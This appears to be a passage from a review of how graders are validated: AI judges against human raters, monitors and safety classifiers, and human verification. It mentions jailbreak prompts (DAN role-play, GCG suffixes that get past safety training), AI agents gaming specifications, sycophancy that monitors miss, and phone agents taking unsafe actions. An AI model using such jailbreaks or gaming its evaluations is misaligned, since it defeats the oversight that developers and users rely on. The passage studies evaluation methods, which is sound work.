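These results undermine the claim that these judges could replace a typical rater. They don't prove that the judges were less accurate than people, because the ratings are opinions and the raters may share preferences or mistakes.

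#### Items on which people disagree

The researchers also sorted items by how closely people agreed on them. All six raters gave the same "why" score to only 21% of commit messages, and their ratings for half of the messages were at least two points apart.

On this contested half, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63 and the held-out person's was 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 seems far better than people when its score is compared instead with people's agreement with each other, which was 0.40.

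On contested ratings of content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo still led the held-out person by 0.43 in both programming languages after this correction. This lead may come from how contested items are chosen. If researchers pick only the yes-or-no questions on which two people disagree, those two agree on 0% of the questions. A third person agrees with exactly one of the two on every question, so their average agreement with the two is 50%. The third person's agreement is higher only because the researchers didn't use that person's answers to choose the questions.

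To test this explanation, the researchers put a person in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested. The person's lead was 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was 0.26 and 0.30. GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage is therefore not evidence that it judges difficult cases better than people do.

The commit messages had six raters, so the researchers could use three to decide which messages were contested and the other three to provide the ratings for the comparison. Averaged over all 20 ways of choosing the first three, GPT-4's lead on contested "why" ratings was only 0.03.

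Selection can also make a judge look worse, because people's agreement is perfect by definition on items that everyone rated the same. When the researchers excluded the held-out person's ratings from this sorting as well, human agreement on the clearest commit messages fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 still did significantly worse than people on both. Mistral Large's shortfall on the clearest readability items fell from 0.27 to 0.13, which could have been due to chance.

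#### Newer judges

The researchers gave the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and to two systems that combine several AI verdicts. Each of the five agreed with the median more closely than the original judge did on at most four of the nine rows. On the conciseness of Java summaries, GPT-5.5's agreement was −0.01, no better than chance.

There were exceptions. CodeVisionary, in which several AI agents negotiate a score, roughly matched the held-out person on conciseness and scored higher on readability (0.52 compared with 0.40).

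The comparison favored the original judges, because the earlier studies had picked them as the best of several on the same data, and the newer models had to use those studies' prompts. Greater ability may also not help much on this kind of task, since a model can be very accurate at interpreting code and still apply a different standard than the raters for how short a concise summary should be.

#### A single score

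For anyone who needs to rank judges by one number, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* proposes Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It is 0 for a random scorer and 1 for a judge that is as close to people's ratings as people are to each other's:

HCA = Σ *w* (*R* − *J*) / Σ *w* (*R* − *H*)

*J* is the average distance between the judge's rating of an item and the human ratings, and *H* is the average distance between pairs of human ratings. *R* is the expected distance for a random scorer who ignores the item but uses each score as often as people do overall. The weight *w* is *R* − *H*, or zero if that is negative. Here is an example in which all five scores are equally common overall:

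| Human ratings | Judge's rating | *R* | *H* | *J* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | Any | 1.73 | 2.67 | – | 0 |

The judge's HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60. The third item doesn't count, because people disagreed on it more than random scorers would.

On the second item, the judge's rating is closer to people's ratings than those ratings are to each other, because it chose the most common one. A judge can therefore score above 1 without judging better than people do. CodeVisionary scored 1.13 on readability, where people agree so little that the human level is close to the random level.

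#### A task on which judges match people

AI judges match individual people on some tasks. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three experts compared each of 1,994 answers with a correct answer and gave it full, half or no credit. The average kappa between two experts was 0.80. The researchers compared each of 54 models with each expert separately, so the test was the same for models and people. The best model had an average kappa of 0.81, and many others came close.

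The task is probably the main reason for the better result. Checking an answer against a correct one is mostly a question of fact, while raters can have different standards for fluency or readability. Choosing the best of 54 models on the same data also raises the top score a little, but that can't explain why so many models came close to the experts.

### Ten AI incidents

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports of harm involving AI. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot that compared models with people. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents in five ways, including rating the severity of ten types of harm and choosing a risk level under the EU's AI Act.

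The reviewers often disagreed. MIT measured their agreement with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, and the scores were 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on EU risk level. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on labels, which MIT used to score eight models. Several models matched or beat the human baseline on three of the five classifications without changes to their instructions.

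A baseline of 0.31 is easy to beat, and the comparison also favours the models, because they were scored against the consensus while the reviewers were scored against each other. Suppose two reviewers agree on seven of ten incidents and settle each of the other three in favour of one of them. They agree with each other 70% of the time, but on average each matches the consensus 85% of the time. A model that matched the consensus 75% of the time would beat the 70% baseline even though it matched the consensus less often than the reviewers did. However, 85% is too high a baseline, because the reviewers wrote the consensus themselves. Scoring a third reviewer who took no part in the discussion against the consensus would give a fairer one.

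The models did worst on EU risk level, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. MIT asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially for ratings that differed from the consensus, and to suggest five clarifications to the instructions. MIT tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every classification.

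However, MIT developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents that it used to score them, so the scores may overstate how well the clarifications would work on new incidents. Trying several prompts on so few cases can also produce a good score by luck. Suppose a model matches the consensus on 60% of incidents in general, and none of six new prompts changes that rate. Each prompt would still have a 17% chance of scoring at least eight out of ten. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of the six did so would be 67%.

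The pilot shows that better instructions helped on its ten incidents, but not how well they will work on others. MIT treats differences of one or two incidents as noise and plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

### One rater or the average of nine

At the other extreme, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a reliability of 0.996 for nine people who scored 300 AI-written answers from 0 to 100. This is the reliability of the nine people's average score, not of any one person's scores. If another nine similar people scored the same answers, their average would be almost identical.

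The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability of one rater, *r*, into the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Working backwards from 0.996 with nine raters gives about 0.965 for one. Tiwari also reports that pairs of raters had an average correlation of 0.967, which is consistent with this. One rater was therefore nearly as reliable as the panel, but the difference can be much larger when people agree less:

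| Reliability of one rater | Average of three | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.965 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

The first row uses the agreement of the nine students who rated readability. Their alpha isn't exactly the measure the formula assumes, but it is close enough for a rough calculation. One paper could report the reliability of these ratings as 0.23 and another as 0.73. The higher figure is right for someone who will use the average of nine ratings as a reference standard, and the lower one for someone who wants to know whether a judge could replace one student.

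Reliability also limits any judge's expected correlation with a set of scores, which can be no higher than the square root of the scores' reliability. A judge that perfectly predicted the students' shared opinion would have a correlation of about 0.48 with one student's scores and 0.85 with the average of nine students' scores.

For Tiwari's panel, that limit is nearly 1, but the study's two AI judges fell far below it. LLaMA-3-8B's scores correlated at 0.28 with the average human score, and Qwen2.5-7B's at 0.34. Noise in the human scores can't explain correlations that low. The panel members agreed unusually closely, perhaps because a very small language model had written the answers and many were plainly bad. Both judges were also small models, so the result is little evidence about stronger ones.

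### Agreement, consistency and bias

Tiwari's judges were still very consistent. When they scored the same answer three times, LLaMA gave the same score each time on 97% of answers and Qwen on 92%. Norman and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger study of 21 judges on three benchmarks, with about 541,000 verdicts.

#### What the agreement figure covers

On MT-Bench, the 21 judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. For each judge, the two figures differed by 34 to 41 percentage points, which Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement.

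Chance agreement can't explain most of the gap between the judge's 85% agreement with people and its reported kappa of about 0.48. If chance alone would produce 33% agreement, the kappa would be (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The two reported figures seem to cover different items, because the percentage leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. The 2023 results fit this explanation. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.49.

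Much of the gap therefore probably comes from judges and people disagreeing about what counts as a tie. Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa alongside percentage agreement is still sound, provided both numbers cover the same items.

#### Why MT-Bench barely separates the judges

The judges' kappas on MT-Bench are also close to the level at which people agree with each other. In 2023, two people agreed 63% of the time with ties included, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. When people disagree this much, their votes can't distinguish a good judge from a very good one. JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify objectively correct answers, separates them much better:

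| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 |

A developer who looked only at MT-Bench would see almost no progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among the 21 judges on MT-Bench but second-worst on JudgeBench. The researchers turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of several newer models, so these figures may understate what those models can do.

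#### Consistent but biased

A judge that compares two answers should give the same verdict whichever answer comes first. Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the difference between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first, with each pair shown in both orders. They also counted how often a judge changed its verdict when the order changed. The results for four judges on MT-Bench show why both measures are useful:

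| Judge | Reliability on repeated runs | Position bias | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.99 | 19 points | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 13 points | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.4 points | 4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.89 | 2 points | 18% |

Qwen was the most consistent judge in the study and also the most biased. It resembles the two weld inspectors who repeated every verdict and always missed the same 12 cracks. MiniMax had little position bias but changed its verdict almost as often as Qwen when the order of the answers was swapped. Some of its changes favoured the first answer and others the second, so they mostly cancelled out. Some may have had nothing to do with the order, since MiniMax was also less consistent than Qwen on repeated runs.

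Consistency is less informative for a language model than for a person. Repeating a diagnosis months later suggests that a pathologist has a settled view, but a model may repeat a verdict only because its "temperature" is set to zero, which makes it nearly always choose its most likely output. The researchers used that setting, and they cite earlier work in which AI judges repeated over 95% of verdicts at zero temperature but as few as 70% at a temperature of one.

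The judges showed almost no tendency to favour longer answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had fooled GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model more than 90% of the time by padding an answer with a reworded copy of its own list. The two studies measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much this bias has decreased.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Some automated graders run tests instead of asking a language model. SWE-bench Verified gives an AI agent a real problem from an open-source software project and runs tests to check its patch (a proposed code change). The project's maintainers may still reject a patch that passes.

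METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 patches written by AI for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had already merged. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below their test scores before the adjustment and 24 points below after it. So strict or inconsistent reviewing accounted for part of the gap, but most of it remained.

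#### What the adjustment assumes

METR's adjustment is the Rogan-Gladen formula with a false acceptance rate of zero. It assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, the share of patches that are good would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41% instead of 50%.

The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so an acceptance rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. METR did not include this uncertainty in its confidence intervals.

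Many of the rejections of human patches were probably over small matters of taste, since the maintainers rated the human patches, on average, as about 90% of the way to being acceptable. A rejection therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the patch was bad or the maintainer wrong. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the automatic checks that projects normally run. However, some maintainers may have recognised patches that their project had already merged, which would make 68% too high.

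#### What the tests missed

Maintainers rejected some AI patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which means the tests had missed a fault. They rejected others that worked but were badly written, which the tests weren't designed to detect. Only the first kind of rejection shows that the grader was wrong about whether the code worked.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. This could make the gap look too large if the tests failed valid patches. OpenAI warns in *Separating signal from noise* that such tests often check for one particular solution and may fail others that work. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. That is reassuring, but the sample was small and not random.

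The AI agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the results don't show how often maintainers would accept patches from current models.

Other validation studies could use this method by mixing previously accepted human work with the AI outputs under review. They would need more human work than the 47 patches reviewed here, because halving the uncertainty in the 68% figure would take about 190.

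## Validation studies of safety classifiers and monitors

METR's maintainers judged whole patches, including their style, while a safety classifier or monitor checks only whether an output or action breaks a rule. Its results are still hard to validate because violations are usually rare, a single miss can do serious harm, and the written rules leave some cases open.

### Misses, false alarms and unclear rules

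When developers average a grader's scores over many answers, scores that are too high partly offset scores that are too low, but a monitor's false alarm about one output doesn't undo the harm from a violation it missed in another.

Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, tested 23 AI classifiers on 850 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. In their own system, CourtGuard, one AI agent argues that a response breaks a written policy, a second defends it and a third decides. One version of CourtGuard was right almost exactly as often as GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI model that also applies a written policy, but the two made different errors:

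| Classifier | Correct verdicts | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard | 91.8% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 91.9% | 9.9% | 6.9% |

About 40% of the test responses were unsafe. If only 100 of 10,000 responses were unsafe, CourtGuard would miss about 4 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard about 10, but CourtGuard would raise about 400 more false alarms. CourtGuard's accuracy would be 89% and GPT-OSS-Safeguard's 93%, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick GPT-OSS-Safeguard, even though it would miss more than twice as many violations.

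Safety policies can also be ambiguous. A policy against "offensive language" may not specify whether quoting a slur in a history lesson breaks it. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, argue that the remedy for disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. Better training helps if they misunderstood the task, for example by labelling the user's request instead of the reply. Clearer wording helps if the policy is ambiguous, but neither remedy resolves a difference in values.

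Small changes to the scoring rules can matter more than differences between models. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents that operate smartphones act when the next tap could do harm. Whether an action is acceptable depends on what the agent may do without asking. For instance, it may send a message if the user told it to, but not if the user only asked for a draft. When they rescored 200 stored actions by Gemini 3.1 Pro under a different version of these rules, the share judged unsafe rose from 7.5% to 34%.

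### How often people agree on safety labels

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, built a test of safety classifiers in 13 language settings, with rules taken from AI regulations. Their study and the two above all measured human agreement, but on different things:

| Study | What people labelled | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, all items | Requests and responses | 1,040 items, ten people each | 81.6% with the dataset's labels |
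| Zhao and colleagues, responses only | Responses near the edge of a rule | 260 items, ten people each | 72.6% with the dataset's labels |
| Suleymanov and colleagues | Responses to nine kinds of prompt | 850 items, three people | Kappa from 0.475 to 1.0 |
| Tang and colleagues, representative | Actions proposed by phone agents | 158 items, two people | 86.1%, kappa 0.781 |
| Tang and colleagues, borderline | Actions proposed by phone agents | 40 items, two people | 85.0%, kappa 0.748 |

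None of these figures is an accuracy rate. In the first two rows, five language models supplied the reference labels, and the researchers kept an item only if at least four of them agreed. This probably removed many of the hardest items, so people might have matched the labels less often on an unfiltered set.

#### The same score as a person

An agreement rate such as 72.6% can also hide misses. The larger version of BabelGuard, a classifier trained by Zhao and colleagues, caught only 49% of the unsafe responses but flagged almost none of the safe ones. If half of the responses were unsafe, it would match about 75% of the labels, slightly more than an individual person did. A developer who compared only these two agreement rates might conclude that the classifier was as good as a person, although it missed about half of the violations. People may have missed many too, but the agreement rates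 don't separate their misses from their false alarms.

Pooling people's answers helped less than expected. If each person had a 72.6% chance of matching the label on any response, independently of the others, a majority of the ten would match it 89% of the time. The majority actually matched it 82.7% of the time, counting ties as mismatches, so disagreements with the label clustered on particular responses. On about 45 of the 260 responses, the majority didn't support the dataset's label. More votes from similar people wouldn't settle whether the AI models were wrong about these responses, the people were wrong, or the rule was unclear.

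#### Why kappa and raw agreement rank datasets differently

Suleymanov and colleagues' nine sets of responses came from different kinds of prompt. The DAN prompts tell the model to play a character with no restrictions. The GCG prompts end with text that an algorithm has optimised to get past the model's safety training. People agreed more often on the DAN responses, but kappa was higher for the GCG responses.

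As with the eye specialists who examined dogs, the mix of verdicts explains the difference. To estimate that mix, assume that all three people labelled every response. When they weren't unanimous, two of them still agreed, so one of the three possible pairs matched. This gives the agreement between pairs, and together with kappa it also gives the mix of labels:

| | DAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| All three people agreed | 92% | 80% |
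| Agreement between pairs | 95% | 87% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 89% | 52% |
| Share of labels that were the less common one | 6% | 41% |
| Agreement on the less common label | 56% | 84% |
| Kappa | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Nearly all the DAN labels were the same, almost certainly "safe", because the paper's overall results imply that only about four of the 100 DAN responses were unsafe. When one person called a DAN response unsafe, another person agreed only 56% of the time, and that figure matters more than the 92% for anyone validating a monitor.

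The paper's separate results for DAN need correcting. For all 23 classifiers, they are identical to the results for another set, AutoDAN, in which 54 of 100 responses were unsafe. One group of results is probably a copy of the other.

The two perfect kappas also don't show that people can tell safe responses from unsafe ones. The classifiers' scores imply that every response in one set was safe and every response in the other was unsafe. If everyone gives every item the same label, observed and chance agreement are both 100%, and the formula for kappa becomes zero divided by zero. Without these two sets, the average kappa falls from 0.79 to 0.72.

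#### Judging actions instead of text

Tang and colleagues took more care than most to keep their labels independent. The two experts who assigned the labels worked in the internet industry. They saw the user's instruction, recent history, screen, rules and proposed action, but not the agent's name, the automatic score or each other's labels.

The experts agreed about equally often on borderline and representative actions. But there were only 40 borderline actions, and the 95% confidence interval for kappa on them runs from 0.57 to 0.91, which is too wide to show that borderline cases are easy.

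They could choose "safe", "unsafe" or a third label for actions that did nothing useful. In the main test, one agent, AutoGLM 9B, took an unsafe action in 9.5% of cases and the safe action in 19%. The rest of the time it tapped somewhere irrelevant or otherwise failed to act. With only two labels, people might have counted those failures as safe behaviour.

By contrast, Suleymanov and colleagues checked CourtGuard's handling of privacy and copyright cases by showing a legal expert its verdicts and reasoning. The expert agreed with 31 of 33. Like the Greek teachers who saw a suggested score, the expert might have reached different conclusions without seeing CourtGuard's first.

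### Why a random sample reveals little about misses

A random sample of ordinary outputs has a realistic mix of cases but may include hardly any violations.

In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied probes, which are monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. For one check, a panel of three AI judges labelled 200 responses from a small Llama model to users who kept pressing it to agree with them. The panel labelled two responses unsafe.

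Suppose a monitor catches both violations in the sample. Its measured detection rate is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 100%, because a monitor that catches only 16% of violations would still catch both about 2.5% of the time (0.16 × 0.16). If the monitor catches one of the two, the interval runs from about 1% to 99%. The false alarm rate can be estimated much more precisely, because the sample has 198 safe responses. A monitor that flagged 10 of them would have a false alarm rate of 5%, with an interval from about 2% to 9%.

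Even a perfect score requires many violations before it means much:

| Violations in the sample, all caught | Lower end of the 95% interval | Random items needed if 1% are violations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 200 |
| 10 | 69% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 93% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 96% | 10,000 |

These intervals assume that the labels are correct, which is doubtful here. The judges disagreed on six of the 200 responses. At least four of those six were labeled "safe", and changing two of those labels would double the number of violations. Llama Guard's kappas with the other two judges were only 0.24 and 0.28, while those two had a kappa of 0.80 with each other. The definition of the target matters even more. In another set of labels for the same scenario, which measured something different, 66 of 200 items were positive.

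In the submitted draft of their paper, Li and colleagues reported agreement figures from a human check of the AI judges' labels. They later withdrew the figures because they could not recover the completed label sheets. They also had no record of who the annotators were or how they had been recruited. Withdrawing the figures was right, since nobody could have verified them, but it leaves the judges' labels without human validation.

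#### Predicting the right thing

A monitor can also do well at a different task from the one its users care about. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a graphic description of domestic violence and the model refuses. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests gives this case a score of 0.998 out of 1, while a probe trained to predict unsafe responses gives it 0.069. Both scores are right, because the request is harmful and the response is safe. But a developer who validated the first probe on harmful requests would learn little about how well it predicts what the model will do.

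A monitor's measured advantage also depends on what it is compared with. Li and colleagues compared monitors by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a monitor scores a random violation higher than a random acceptable case. In one scenario, their probes beat a simple detector of refusal phrases by 0.385. Against the best AI judge for each task, the probes led by only 0.018 on harmful requests and trailed by 0.010 on unsafe responses. The researchers picked both the probes and the judges after seeing the results, so neither small difference is strong evidence that one method is better.

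### AutoMonitor-Bench

Researchers can address the shortage of violations by collecting them deliberately. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,505 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair respond to the same task, but only one contains misbehaviour. A monitor therefore can't succeed by recognising a dangerous topic, and researchers can count misses and false alarms separately. With 1,505 violations, a measured miss rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.

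The benchmark covers three kinds of misbehaviour:

- Safety and permission violations, such as harmful advice or insecure code.
- Sycophancy and bias, where a hint in the question leads the model to a wrong answer.
- Specification gaming, where the model exploits a loophole in how someone will evaluate its work.

Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors, mostly cheap ones because monitoring every output is expensive. None is among today's strongest models. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Differences in flagging threshold would produce this pattern. The monitors also differed in skill, since some were worse than others on both measures.

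When monitors had to quote the passage that showed misbehaviour, they missed fewer safety and permission violations but raised many more false alarms about them. The requirement helped little with sycophancy, which monitors often missed whether or not they had to quote evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that a hint's influence may spread through a whole chain of reasoning and leave no single passage to quote.

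The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor. Training on insecure code cut its miss rate on new examples of insecure code from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but the trained model missed 86% of specification gaming in code. After training on all the data, the model missed 70% of cases in a test of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. A validation set that contains only familiar violations can therefore make a monitor look much more reliable than it is.

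#### Who checked the labels?

The benchmark's labels came from several sources, and each has a weakness.

For harmful advice, Yang and colleagues used an existing dataset in which people had compared two replies to the same request, and labelled the preferred reply benign and the other misbehaviour. But the preferred reply may still be harmful, and the other may be harmless. If a monitor flags a harmful reply that was labelled benign, the benchmark counts a false alarm, so some of the extra false alarms in this category may be correct verdicts.

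To test for sycophancy, the researchers used multiple-choice questions with an added hint pointing to a wrong answer. They labelled a response as misbehaviour if the model gave the suggested answer and as benign if it gave the correct one. This rule is objective, but it doesn't prove that the hint caused the mistake. If errors unrelated to the hint were spread evenly across the three wrong options, about a third would match the suggested answer. A monitor that passed such an error would be marked as missing sycophancy even though there was none. The shorter of the two monitoring prompts also used the word "misbehavior" without defining it, so a monitor may have noticed the hint's influence and not considered it misbehaviour.

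For specification gaming, two people reviewed each response, which counted as misbehaviour only if both judged it to be. Yang and colleagues call the reviewers "domain experts" in the main text, but describe them in the appendix as PhD students with training in psychology and data science. They don't report how often the two reviewers agreed before unclear cases were discarded, so readers can't tell how much disagreement the filtering removed.

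AutoMonitor-Bench keeps only clear cases, which makes its labels more trustworthy but leaves out the borderline cases that monitors also have to judge in real use. It is therefore better suited to comparing monitors than to predicting how many violations a monitor will miss in use.

### People who review an agent's actions

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before a risky step, such as deleting files or making a payment. There seems to be little published data on how often people approve requests they should refuse.

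Tang and colleagues' experts did a similar job under easier conditions when they labelled the phone agents' actions. Every case came from a moment the researchers had already identified as risky, and the experts had no task of their own to finish. Someone who approves an agent's requests all day sees mostly harmless ones and wants to get on with their work. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the experts' performance may be a poor guide to how well that person would do.

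Approval records aren't enough to calculate a user's detection rate. Suppose five of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a user approves 980 and refuses 20. The refusals could include all five harmful requests or none of them, so the detection rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

A blind test like the one with planted mammograms could measure how reliably users catch harmful requests. The developer would occasionally insert a harmful request, and the software would block the action even if the user approved it. A user who handles 50 requests a day, 1% of them planted, would take 100 days to see 50 planted requests. Fifty users could supply that many in two days, but each would see only about one, so the result would be an average that doesn't show which users are careful.

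The test should also include harmless requests that look as technical or alarming as the harmful ones. A user may refuse a harmful request because they don't understand it, much as AutoGLM avoided harm by failing to act. If the user refuses harmless requests equally often, the refusals don't show that the user can recognise danger.

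## Second opinions, panels and audits of human answer keys

A developer who doubts one labeller's verdicts can pay for verdicts from other people or for an audit of the finished labels. Either helps more if the extra people make different mistakes from the first labeller.

### A second inspector

Suppose two inspectors each miss 20% of defects. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 4% of defects (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same 20%, the second inspector finds nothing new. Real pairs usually fall between these extremes, like the fingerprint examiners who repeated 15% of one another's wrong exclusions.

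The result also depends on what happens when the inspectors disagree. Say that each also flags 10% of acceptable items, that all their errors are independent, and that 50 of 1,000 items are defective:

| Rule | Defects missed (of 50) | Acceptable items flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector decides | 10 | 95 |
| Flag if either objects | 2 | about 180 |
| Flag only if both object | 18 | about 10 |

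Flagging an item when either inspector objects makes sense if a miss is the worse error, and requiring both to object makes sense if a false alarm is worse. A single inspector could also reduce one kind of error by moving their threshold, but would make more of the other kind than the pair would. Under the bell-curve model from the first section, an inspector working alone who cut misses to 4% would flag about 35% of acceptable items, compared with 19% for the pair.

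The second inspector needs to examine only some of the items. Under the "both" rule, an item that the first inspector passed will pass anyway, so the second needs to see only the 135 flagged items. Under the "either" rule, the second needs to see only the 865 that passed. Rechecking doubtful verdicts didn't work for See's weapons inspectors, although it sounds more efficient than these two methods.

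### Verifying fingerprint identifications

Fingerprint laboratories use a second examiner to verify the first one's conclusion. *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) tested how well this works. In the first two phases, 109 examiners compared latent prints with prints from three known people. In the third phase, other examiners checked some of the identifications.

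| | First examiner | Verifying examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identifications | 42 of 1,398 (3.0%) | 0 of 15 (0.0%) |
| Wrong exclusions | 235 of 3,138 (7.5%) | 15 of 517 (2.9%) |

Both error rates fell, but the two columns describe different tasks. The verifiers saw only pairs that the first examiner had called a match, so someone had already correctly identified all 517 matching pairs in the second column. Pairs that first examiners had wrongly excluded or found inconclusive were left out. Verifiers also had one person's prints to compare instead of three people's.

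Checking only identifications applies the "both" rule, which can lose correct matches but never add any, so the drop from 7.5% to 2.9% doesn't show that verification recovers missed matches. The verifiers rejected 15 of the 517 correct identifications and found another 15 inconclusive. A laboratory that reported only the identifications both examiners accepted would have lost about 6% of the correct ones.

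The evidence on wrong identifications is better, though it comes from only 15 verdicts. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong identifications a verifier would accept is 0% to 22%. Even at 22%, verification would reduce the false positive rate from 3.0% to about 0.7%.

However, many of the 42 errors may have been unusually easy to catch, because a second examiner is unlikely to repeat a clerical slip. In 35 of them, the examiner seems to have made such a slip, for example by writing down the left index finger instead of the right, although the researchers couldn't be certain. Only three of the 42 happened when none of the three people had left the print, an error rate of 0.2% for such trials, which is close to the rate in the 2025 test.

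#### Who should take the second look

A different person seems to catch mistakes better than the person who made them. Examiners who unknowingly rechecked their own wrong identifications confirmed 5 of 16, while examiners who checked someone else's confirmed none of 15.

The study also suggests that laboratories should check exclusions. The researchers returned 87 wrong exclusions to the examiners who had made them, with only the correct person's prints for comparison. The examiners then made the correct identification in 64 cases. In a real case nobody knows which exclusions are wrong or whose prints to send, so a laboratory would correct fewer.

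Verifiers who saw two earlier verdicts accepted 73% of correct identifications and 3 of 85 wrong ones. Those who saw only one verdict accepted 94% of correct identifications. The two groups checked different prints, and the prints given to those who saw two verdicts may have been harder. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that knowing the earlier verdicts may have biased the verifiers, but two colleagues' agreement would probably make a verifier more willing to accept an identification.

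### Voting, adjudication and discussion

Adding more people and taking a majority vote helps a lot if their errors are independent. Real items vary in difficulty, though, and people tend to fail on the same hard ones. Suppose each person is right on 80% of yes-or-no items overall. In the last column of this table, that average comes from being right 90% of the time on most items but only 40% of the time on the hardest fifth:

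| Who decides | Accuracy if all items are equally hard | Accuracy if a fifth are much harder |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 85% |
| Majority of nine | 98% | 85% |

On the hard items, most people are wrong, so voting makes the label worse. A majority vote of nine people is right on 27% of these items, compared with 40% for one person. Going from three people to nine makes the labels more stable but hardly more accurate.

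For ratings on a scale, researchers often take the median, which limits the influence of one extreme rater. Scores of 2, 8 and 9 have a median of 8 but an average of 6.3. But the median can hide disagreement. If five people rate an answer 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the median is 3, although four of them thought the answer was very bad or very good.

In adjudication, another expert settles the items on which the first raters disagreed. This can cost less than having a third rater judge every item. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time disagree on 32% of yes-or-no items. If an equally accurate and independent adjudicator settles those items, accuracy rises to 90%, the same as with a majority vote of three such raters. With an adjudicator who is right 95% of the time, it rises to 94%. In both cases, the adjudicator never sees the 4% of items on which both raters made the same mistake.

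An adjudicator who reads the earlier verdicts may also stay too close to them, as the Greek teachers did with suggested scores. Hiding the raters' names and seniority when the adjudicator reads their reasons would at least prevent deference to the more senior rater.

#### Does discussion make people right?

Raters who discuss an item until they agree will end with perfect agreement whether or not they are right, so it is more useful to compare the accuracy of discussion with that of a vote. Three independent raters who are each 80% accurate will split on 48% of items, and the majority will be right in 80% of those splits. Discussion is therefore more accurate than voting only if it settles more than 80% of the splits correctly.

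Discussion could work better than a vote when one reviewer has seen something the others missed. A reviewer who finds a broken step in a proof can show it to the others, but in a vote could be overruled two to one. Discussion could also work worse, if the most confident or senior person prevails regardless of the evidence. It probably helps more with overlooked defects than with differences in standards, where there is no specific error to show.

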